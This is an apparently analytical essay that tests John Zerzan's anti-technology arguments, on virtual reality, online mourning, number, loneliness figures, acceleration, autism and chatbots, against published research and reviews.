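The essay's central argument is that people accept such things because each new technology promises to make up for what an earlier one took away. They take to it easily because earlier technologies have already reduced what they want and what they can do. It then causes losses of its own, and the cycle repeats. Zerzan thinks virtual reality fills a void that earlier technology left when it flattened direct experience. His other examples are drugs, such as Viagra, on which some men depend, and treatments for the 70 million Americans with insomnia.

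Some cases do follow this pattern. Cars allowed shops and jobs to move beyond walking distance, so people walked less, and gyms sold them time on treadmills. Viagra is a poor example, because ageing causes much of the erectile dysfunction it treats.

Vaccination is a harder case for Zerzan because it wiped out smallpox by 1980, and countries then stopped vaccinating the general public against it, so the chain of problems and remedies ended there. He could still say that the vaccine was a remedy for an earlier advance, since he blames domestication for most infectious disease. But if nearly every human trouble goes back to farming, nearly every invention will count as compensation. The interesting claim is that the compensation fails, and Zerzan has to show that case by case.

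Online mourning is the example in the essay that researchers have studied most directly. Zerzan complains that people tout "virtual bereavement" and "online grieving" as better than being present to comfort mourners. He doesn't spell out the causal chain, but it would run roughly as follows. Cars and distant jobs scatter families, and hospitals take dying out of the home. This leaves mourners more alone, so people send them condolences through websites. Once a message seems to be enough, fewer friends travel to be with them.

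Scholars of death recognize the early part of this account. In *Does the Internet Change How We Die and Mourn?*, Walter, Hourizi and colleagues (2012) discuss the separation of death from everyday life and the grief of people, such as former partners, whose loss others may not acknowledge. But they argue that social network sites can bring grieving back into everyday life, beyond the immediate family. After interviewing Facebook users, Jed Brubaker, Gillian Hayes and Paul Dourish similarly concluded in 2013 that the site expands mourning across time, distance and social groups.

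Utne's *Grieving on Facebook*, for example, describes friends of a woman named Casey who were still writing to her on her page eight months after she died, acknowledging her absence while keeping their ties to her. These messages could not have replaced visits to Casey, but they might have replaced visits to her family, which is what Zerzan worries about. Interviews and descriptions of this kind can't show whether they did. That would require comparing how often people visit the bereaved with and without such pages. For now the evidence favors the view that online mourning supplements in-person company, at least for people who would otherwise have mourned alone.

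The 2020 South Korean television documentary *Meeting You* came closer to what Zerzan feared. In it, a mother put on a headset and met a simulation of her daughter, who had died at seven. The representation stood in for the child herself, which a page of messages does not do. But the program showed one family's experience, which is little evidence of what most mourners want.

### Boellstorff and Chalmers

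Zerzan wrote about Second Life from outside, while the anthropologist Tom Boellstorff spent more than two years there between 2004 and 2007 and published *Coming of Age in Second Life* in 2008. Boellstorff used an avatar, had a house in the virtual world, and studied the residents much as an anthropologist would study a village. He found friendships, romances, quarrels and shared customs, such as how to treat an avatar whose owner has left the keyboard. His findings are strong evidence against Zerzan's description of online life as depthless.

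Boellstorff and Zerzan both see virtual worlds as continuing something older. Boellstorff thinks people have always experienced life through culture, so being human has always been in some sense virtual. Zerzan thinks virtual worlds continue what symbols began, but he regards that beginning as a disaster. Fieldwork among computer users can't settle whether he is right about that.

Boellstorff also does not establish whether friendships in Second Life displaced other friendships, because he deliberately studied the virtual world on its own terms and did not follow residents into their offline lives. Zerzan could accept that all the friendships in the book were real and still object that they lacked physical contact.

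The philosopher David Chalmers defends virtual worlds differently, arguing in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real digital objects. They exist as patterns of data in a computer, have effects, and don't vanish when people stop believing in them. A virtual calculator really calculates, and two people who talk in a virtual world really talk, though a virtual cat is not a cat. Chalmers concludes that people could live meaningful lives in such worlds.

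This is a good answer to Zerzan's description of virtual reality as a "Denial Land" and an inversion of reality, but it doesn't answer his complaint about presence, which would stand even if every virtual object were real. Advertisements are real too, and Zerzan would object to them for what they displace.

Chalmers grants that present-day virtual reality lacks much of bodily experience, and that some people may reasonably prefer a natural environment. He adds that many people already live well in cities, which are largely artificial. Most readers will find that persuasive, but Zerzan also rejects cities, so he would take the comparison as another reason to worry about them. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether ordinary urban life is a good life.

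### Virtual reality after 2008

Zerzan ended his essay by predicting that virtuality would become the norm as it spread through society, "but only with our active consent." Enthusiasts expected something similar. Roush's *Second Earth* (2007) predicted that Second Life and Google Earth, or services like them, would meet. Mass Law Blog's *Welcome to the Metaverse* (2008) quotes his estimate that a true "Metaverse," a vast shared virtual world, might emerge within 10 to 20 years, which would be by 2027 at the latest.

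Companies have spent heavily on the idea. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to signal its commitment. In 2025 Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $19 billion on revenue of about $2.2 billion. In January 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's jobs and shifted investment from virtual worlds to glasses and other wearable devices. Use has stayed low. In monthly surveys during 2025, the PC game store Steam found headsets on at most about 2 percent of its users' computers, though the surveys miss many headsets that work without a computer.

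Zerzan was right that virtual reality needed people's consent, and most people have withheld it so far. This is a problem for his view that earlier losses make each new technology easier to accept, since people should then have welcomed one that promised so much compensation and had so much money behind it. Headsets are uncomfortable and many owners find little to do with them, which is enough to explain why virtual reality has done poorly without a theory of civilization.

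Virtual worlds on ordinary screens have done far better than headsets. Roblox, where users build and share three-dimensional places and games, reported more than 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, many of them children. It is closer than a headset to the Second Life that Zerzan wrote about, but a child who plays there after school has not taken up a second life in his sense. His prediction would look much stronger if virtuality included time spent on phones, a subject he took up in his later books.

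## Screens, number and speed in the books of 2015 and 2021, and comments since

Phones and social media became a main subject for Zerzan in essays written between about 2012 and 2014 and collected in *Why Hope?*. Zerzan (2021) returned to them in a part of *When We Are Human* called "Techno-Madness." By then most of his readers carried a smartphone all day, so he no longer had to base his argument on a virtual world that few people had entered. He also relied more on statistics, especially about loneliness, which makes parts of his case easier to check.

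### Counting and control

In "Numb and Number," Zerzan describes the digital age as the point when counting takes over social life. His examples include big data, standardized tests and algorithms that predict what people will do and increasingly control it. He had argued in 1997 that counting treats unlike things as alike. Measurement picks out one aspect of a thing and gives it a number. Once people have described land, grain or labor in numbers, they can compare and trade it, which is why Zerzan regards number as the key to mastery.

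He supports this with a history of who needed numbers. The Babylonian and Sumerian civilization, which he calls the first real empire, was the first to write numbers down, and "geometry" literally means land measurement. Negative numbers helped medieval bankers record losses. In 1616 Captain John Smith wrote that when he asked Native Americans how many fish they caught, they compared their store in the sea to the hairs on their heads. Zerzan thinks Smith wanted to know how much there was to plunder. Zerzan concludes that people invented numbers to run complex, unequal societies. He mainly criticizes the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who identifies mathematics with the study of being itself.

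This history explains why states need numbers better than it explains where numbers came from. In his 1997 essay Zerzan placed number before agriculture, and therefore before any state, but here he says that counting began with domestication. His best evidence is the linguist Daniel Everett's report that the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no numbers. In 2008 Everett, Michael Frank and two colleagues published tests in which Pirahã adults could match a row of objects exactly while it stayed in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember it. Number words do look like an invention, since the Pirahã live without them. But they seem to help memory, which would be useful to a forager checking that everyone has come back to camp as well as to a tax collector.

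Zerzan also writes that people can count and measure "only the lifeless," but a nurse who takes a pulse is measuring something alive. She ignores almost everything else about the patient while she does it, which does harm only if somebody later treats the number as the whole patient. The narrower complaint, that people mistake a measurement for the whole person, applies well to algorithms, because a program given only an applicant's score cannot detect what the score left out.

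Zerzan adds that people are getting worse with numbers even as numbers become more dominant. Cashiers no longer need to work out change, and a friend of his met a teenager who could not read a clock face. The decline is plausible, because machines now do the counting. But if counting is a form of estrangement, it is hard to see why he should regret that people are losing the skill.

### Simulated touch and satellite navigation

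"Next What?" is a reply to Next Nature, a website whose writers say technology is becoming a new kind of nature. Zerzan answers with a list of products. A Japanese device from 2011 transmits French kisses, a vest delivers hugs, and a Finnish company imitates texture on a screen. Some nursing homes bathe residents in coffin-shaped washing machines. A phone app sorts a baby's cries into five meanings, though parents managed without one for about two million years. Zerzan asks whether people are losing their "grounding as physical beings."

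Few people ever used the kissing machine. The machine that washes people matters more, because a frail resident cannot easily refuse it and a bath may be the only time that day anyone touches them. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) pooled 137 studies in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health benefits of touch interventions* and found that touch from objects or robots brought physical benefits similar to those of human touch but did less for mental health, roughly as Zerzan would expect. Whether a device does harm still depends on what it replaces. A hug vest is a poor substitute for a visit, but a couple living on different continents may be unable to visit each other.

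Zerzan's claim that satellite navigation erodes map-reading and the sense of direction has better support. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and found that heavier GPS users had worse spatial memory. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more had declined more. That is a very small group, but heavy users did not seem to have turned to GPS because they already had a poor sense of direction.

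### How many friends people have

Zerzan criticizes counting, but he depends heavily on one set of figures. In "Next What?" he writes that the average American adult has 50 percent fewer friends than in the mid-1980s and visits friends less often, and that the number with no friends has tripled. He cites only "many studies" for these claims.

The probable source is *Social Isolation in America* (2006), by Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and Matthew Brashears. They used the General Social Survey, a large national survey that asked people in 1985 and 2004 to name the people they had discussed important matters with in the past six months. The average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08. The share of people who gave no names rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent, which they described as nearly a tripling.

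Zerzan's version changes these findings in two ways. He says the average fell by half, but it fell by 29 percent. The drop was steeper for people outside the family, which may explain his larger figure. More importantly, he refers to friends, whom the survey did not ask about. Many of the people named were spouses, parents or siblings, and someone with several friends might discuss nothing important with any of them.

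Even the original finding is probably wrong. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), Claude Fischer argued that it contradicted other surveys and contained serious anomalies. He suggested that tiring earlier questions or a technical error might explain the missing names, and concluded that Americans' networks probably had not changed much. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found a likelier cause in *Social Isolation in America: An Artifact* (2013). Some interviewers had reported improbably large numbers of people with nobody to talk to. Each name led to further questions, so interviewers who recorded none finished sooner.

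The dates are a problem for Zerzan as well. Facebook opened in February 2004 and the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, so neither could have caused a decline between 1985 and 2004.

Better evidence for part of his claim appeared later. In 2021 the Survey Center on American Life found that 12 percent of Americans said they had no close friends, compared with 3 percent in a Gallup poll in 1990. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, while the 2021 survey was online, where people may find it easier to admit to having no friends. Viji Diane Kannan and Peter Veazie (2023) used diaries in which Americans recorded their days and found that time spent with friends in person fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to about 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic accounts for some of that, but the decline began years before it. Zerzan was right that people were seeing less of their friends, though the figures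 he gave don't show it.

Zerzan told Brian Whitney in a 2016 interview, *If the Future Isn't Somehow Primitive, There Won't Be a Future*, that people are more isolated because of technology, not in spite of it. James Roberts, Philip Young and Meredith David tested a similar claim in *The Epidemic of Loneliness* (2025), which followed nearly 7,000 Dutch adults for nine years. Social media use predicted later loneliness, whether people posted or only read. Loneliness also predicted later use, so part of the connection runs the other way.

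An experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls and texts. Participants spent more time outdoors and with others in person, and their attention and mental health improved. The volunteers had wanted to cut down, and many did not keep the block on throughout, so the effect on other people is uncertain. The study is still good evidence that phones displace presence. It fits less well with the rest of Zerzan's theory, because an app helped people recover some of what they had lost within two weeks, without any change to farming or the division of labor.

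### Acceleration

"Faster! The Age of Acceleration," which first appeared in *Why Hope?* and was reprinted in the 2021 book, draws on the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa's idea that speeding up is built into modern society. Zerzan points to stock markets that trade in billionths of a second and to theaters that shorten plays for tired audiences. He says people feel they never have enough time, yet "less and less happens to us." He also notes that this speed leaves people sitting still in front of screens.

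Rosa argues that faster machines don't leave people with spare time because people take on new tasks more quickly than machines shorten the old ones. An email takes less time than a letter, but someone who answers forty emails may spend longer than someone who once answered five letters. Zerzan traces the process further back, to division of labor and domestication. These existed for thousands of years before email, so they can't by themselves explain why life sped up when it did.

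It is also unclear whether people have less free time. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found that Americans gained four to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003. Zerzan could accept this, since an hour of leisure spent glancing between a television and a phone may still feel rushed, but he would then be describing a shortage of attention more than of time.

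The essay wrongly states that even the speed of light "has been surpassed." Zerzan was probably thinking of the announcement in September 2011 that neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, had travelled faster than light from Switzerland to Italy. In 2012 the experiment's physicists found a badly connected cable in their timing equipment. The claim was already out of date when *Why Hope?* appeared, and Zerzan reprinted it in 2021.

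### Machine psychology

The pandemic closed the library where Zerzan usually did his research, so he used the University of Oregon's online database to help write *When We Are Human*, according to Eugene Weekly's *From A to Zerzan*. This is a small example of his own point that it is very difficult to stay outside the system.

In "Machine Psychology: A Disappearing Act," Zerzan ranks understanding highest in mental life, followed by knowledge, information and data. He thinks people are moving down this scale because screens supply a constant stream of facts and leave no time to reflect on them. He sees signs of the change in everyday speech, in which people "scan" a page and "process" a loss. These words are weak evidence, since people have used machine metaphors such as "letting off steam" for generations without becoming like machines. The improvement in attention among Castelo's volunteers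 is better evidence for his view. Zerzan thinks distraction has political effects too, because people who never reflect can't imagine a different kind of society.

In the chapter, Zerzan repeats his old complaint about Donna Haraway. In *TechnoMadness*, a separate essay despite its title, Zerzan (2019) recalls a conversation with her at a conference in 2001. As he tells it, she said he would get nowhere as an "angry prophet" outside the system and had to "play the game." He is equally impatient with Gandhi, who accepted technology that respected simplicity and self-reliance. Zerzan compares this to accepting cancer if it respects the body. The comparison holds only if all complex technology spreads like a tumor, which is the point in dispute. Gandhi opposed textile mills but praised the sewing machine, and people who choose this way seem neither to surrender to technology nor to give it up.

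In "Can't Go Back," Zerzan discusses ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a counselor, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. People who knew it was a program still responded to it emotionally. Zerzan's explanation is that in a cold world fake connection is better than none. This is simpler than his explanation of 1997, because it requires only that people be lonely, not that they have become like machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was also alarmed, but because he had not realized that brief use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." If ordinary users reacted this way sixty years ago, the reaction did not require the decades of worsening isolation that followed, and it may not require loneliness.

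Today's chatbots are far more convincing than ELIZA. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and socialized less with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so the study can't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people used it more.

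The last essay in "Techno-Madness" tells of LouAnn Dagen, a 66-year-old nursing home resident in Michigan who begged her Amazon Echo to help with her pain and died the next day. Zerzan calls it sad and grotesque to beg a machine for relief. It is sad, but this happened in 2020, when the pandemic kept visitors out of nursing homes, and taking the device away would not have brought anyone to her bedside.

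### The autism essay

"Not So Close Encounters: Distanced in the Age of Autism" is the worst essay in the group. Zerzan argues that people are moving apart and presents autism as probably the most severe example. He describes autistic people as "more or less cut off from the human experience" and says their attachment to routine resembles high-tech culture. He cites autism rates of 1 in 68 in the United States, 1 in 55 in Japan and 1 in 52 in South Korea, and much lower rates in less high-tech countries. He considers the link with technology inescapable.

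A more ordinary explanation for the pattern is that rich countries have more specialists who can diagnose autism, and that doctors have widened the definition over time. Stefan Hansen, Diana Schendel and Erik Parner (2015) calculated that changes in reporting accounted for 60 percent of the rise in autism diagnoses among Danish children born between 1980 and 1991. Bai, Yip and colleagues (2019), who studied about two million children in five countries, attributed roughly 80 percent of the variation in autism risk to inherited genes. Zerzan mentions genetic explanations only to suggest that experts who accept them are blinded by ideology. He also quotes Leo Kanner's 1943 description of autistic children as strangers to the world "from the beginning," but Kanner was writing decades before home computers and thought the condition was inborn.

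The description of autistic people is wrong too. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) had groups of adults pass a story from one person to the next. Autistic groups retained as much of the story as non-autistic groups, and mixed groups lost more. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people rather than from autistic people lacking a capacity for human contact.

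Julian Langer, a writer who shares much of Zerzan's hostility to civilization, reviewed the book in July 2021. *When We Are Human, by John Zerzan* (Langer, 2021) praises many of the essays but calls this one the worst thing by Zerzan that Langer had ever read. Langer had worked with autistic people and thought the essay stereotyped them falsely and placed them below other human beings. Langer also objected on primitivist grounds, arguing that autistic people probably had advantages in hunter-gatherer bands, which may have valued them. Both this argument and the assumption that autism belongs to civilization are conjecture.

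Three days after the date of the review, Zerzan apologized for the essay during his radio show, *Anarchy Radio*. Langer added a note reporting the apology and considered the matter personally resolved, but did not claim to speak for anyone else and left the criticism unchanged.

### Chatbots and machine minds

"Losing Consciousness," in *Why Hope?*, is mostly a survey of philosophers, but it includes Zerzan's most careful argument about machine minds. He objects to scientists who treat the brain as a computer and expect computers to become conscious once they are complex enough. He says that machines can carry out logical operations without awareness, and that nobody knows why bigger brains have consciousness. He therefore asks how anyone could make a conscious machine work without knowing what that would mean.

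This is a fair question to put to an engineer who promises to build a conscious machine, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, because conscious animals evolved without anyone understanding consciousness. And if nobody knows what makes a brain conscious, Zerzan can't be sure that a machine isn't. His theory of symbols gives him another reason for doubt. He thinks that awareness comes before representation and that representation dulls it. On that view, a computer is very unlikely to have a mind, because it only handles symbols.

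In "Faster!" he also remarked that AI had failed to keep up with the fantasies of its believers, and he left this in the 2021 reprint. ChatGPT appeared the following year. In a short newspaper column, Zerzan and Artxmis (2023) wrote that chatbots seemed able to "replace most human symbolic capacities," including writing novels and making art. This is a large change from 1997, when Zerzan credited AI with playing a pretty good game of chess. He still holds that machines don't think. He and Artxmis describe the chatbot as a sophisticated operation that assembles answers from a huge store of data, which they say is "not actual thinking."

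That description fits a program that answers questions from an encyclopedia, but it fits much less well with the AI systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics, because nobody had written down an answer for them to assemble. As with his 1997 judgment, the denial is easier to defend if "thinking" means having experiences.

Zerzan and Artxmis also repeat Turing's prediction, but less accurately than Zerzan did at Stanford. They report that Turing expected people to become more like machines by 2000 and pointed out that machines would not have become more like people. Turing made neither statement. The idea that people were becoming more like machines was Zerzan's own explanation in 1997.

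The new idea in the column is Zerzan and Artxmis's question of whether symbolic culture was worth much in the first place if a machine can reproduce it so easily. Ease of copying is usually a poor measure of worth, since calculators did not make arithmetic useless. But the question is harder to dismiss for writing that people send each other. A chatbot can produce a letter of condolence as graceful as a friend's, and most mourners would still rather have the friend's. Since the words can be equally good, the difference must be that someone who cared about them sat down to write. Zerzan can take this as support for his belief that presence matters most. But it also means that a letter can carry something of the person who wrote it, which is hard to reconcile with his theory of symbols.

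He has since said less about machine intelligence itself. *Anarchy Radio 25-November-2025 (With John Zerzan)* (2025) lists declining literacy, sedentary toddlers and "iPhone blues" among its topics, but not AI. Zerzan (2026), in *What is Society?*, names AI, along with personal computers and smartphones, as a reason why technologies now spread through society in half the time they used to take. He writes again about isolation, not about whether AI thinks, and praises the Lamp Club in New York City and other Luddite groups as "flickers of light." A thinking machine would not change his case much, because it would still depend on miners, chip makers and power stations, and people would still be alone when they talked to it.
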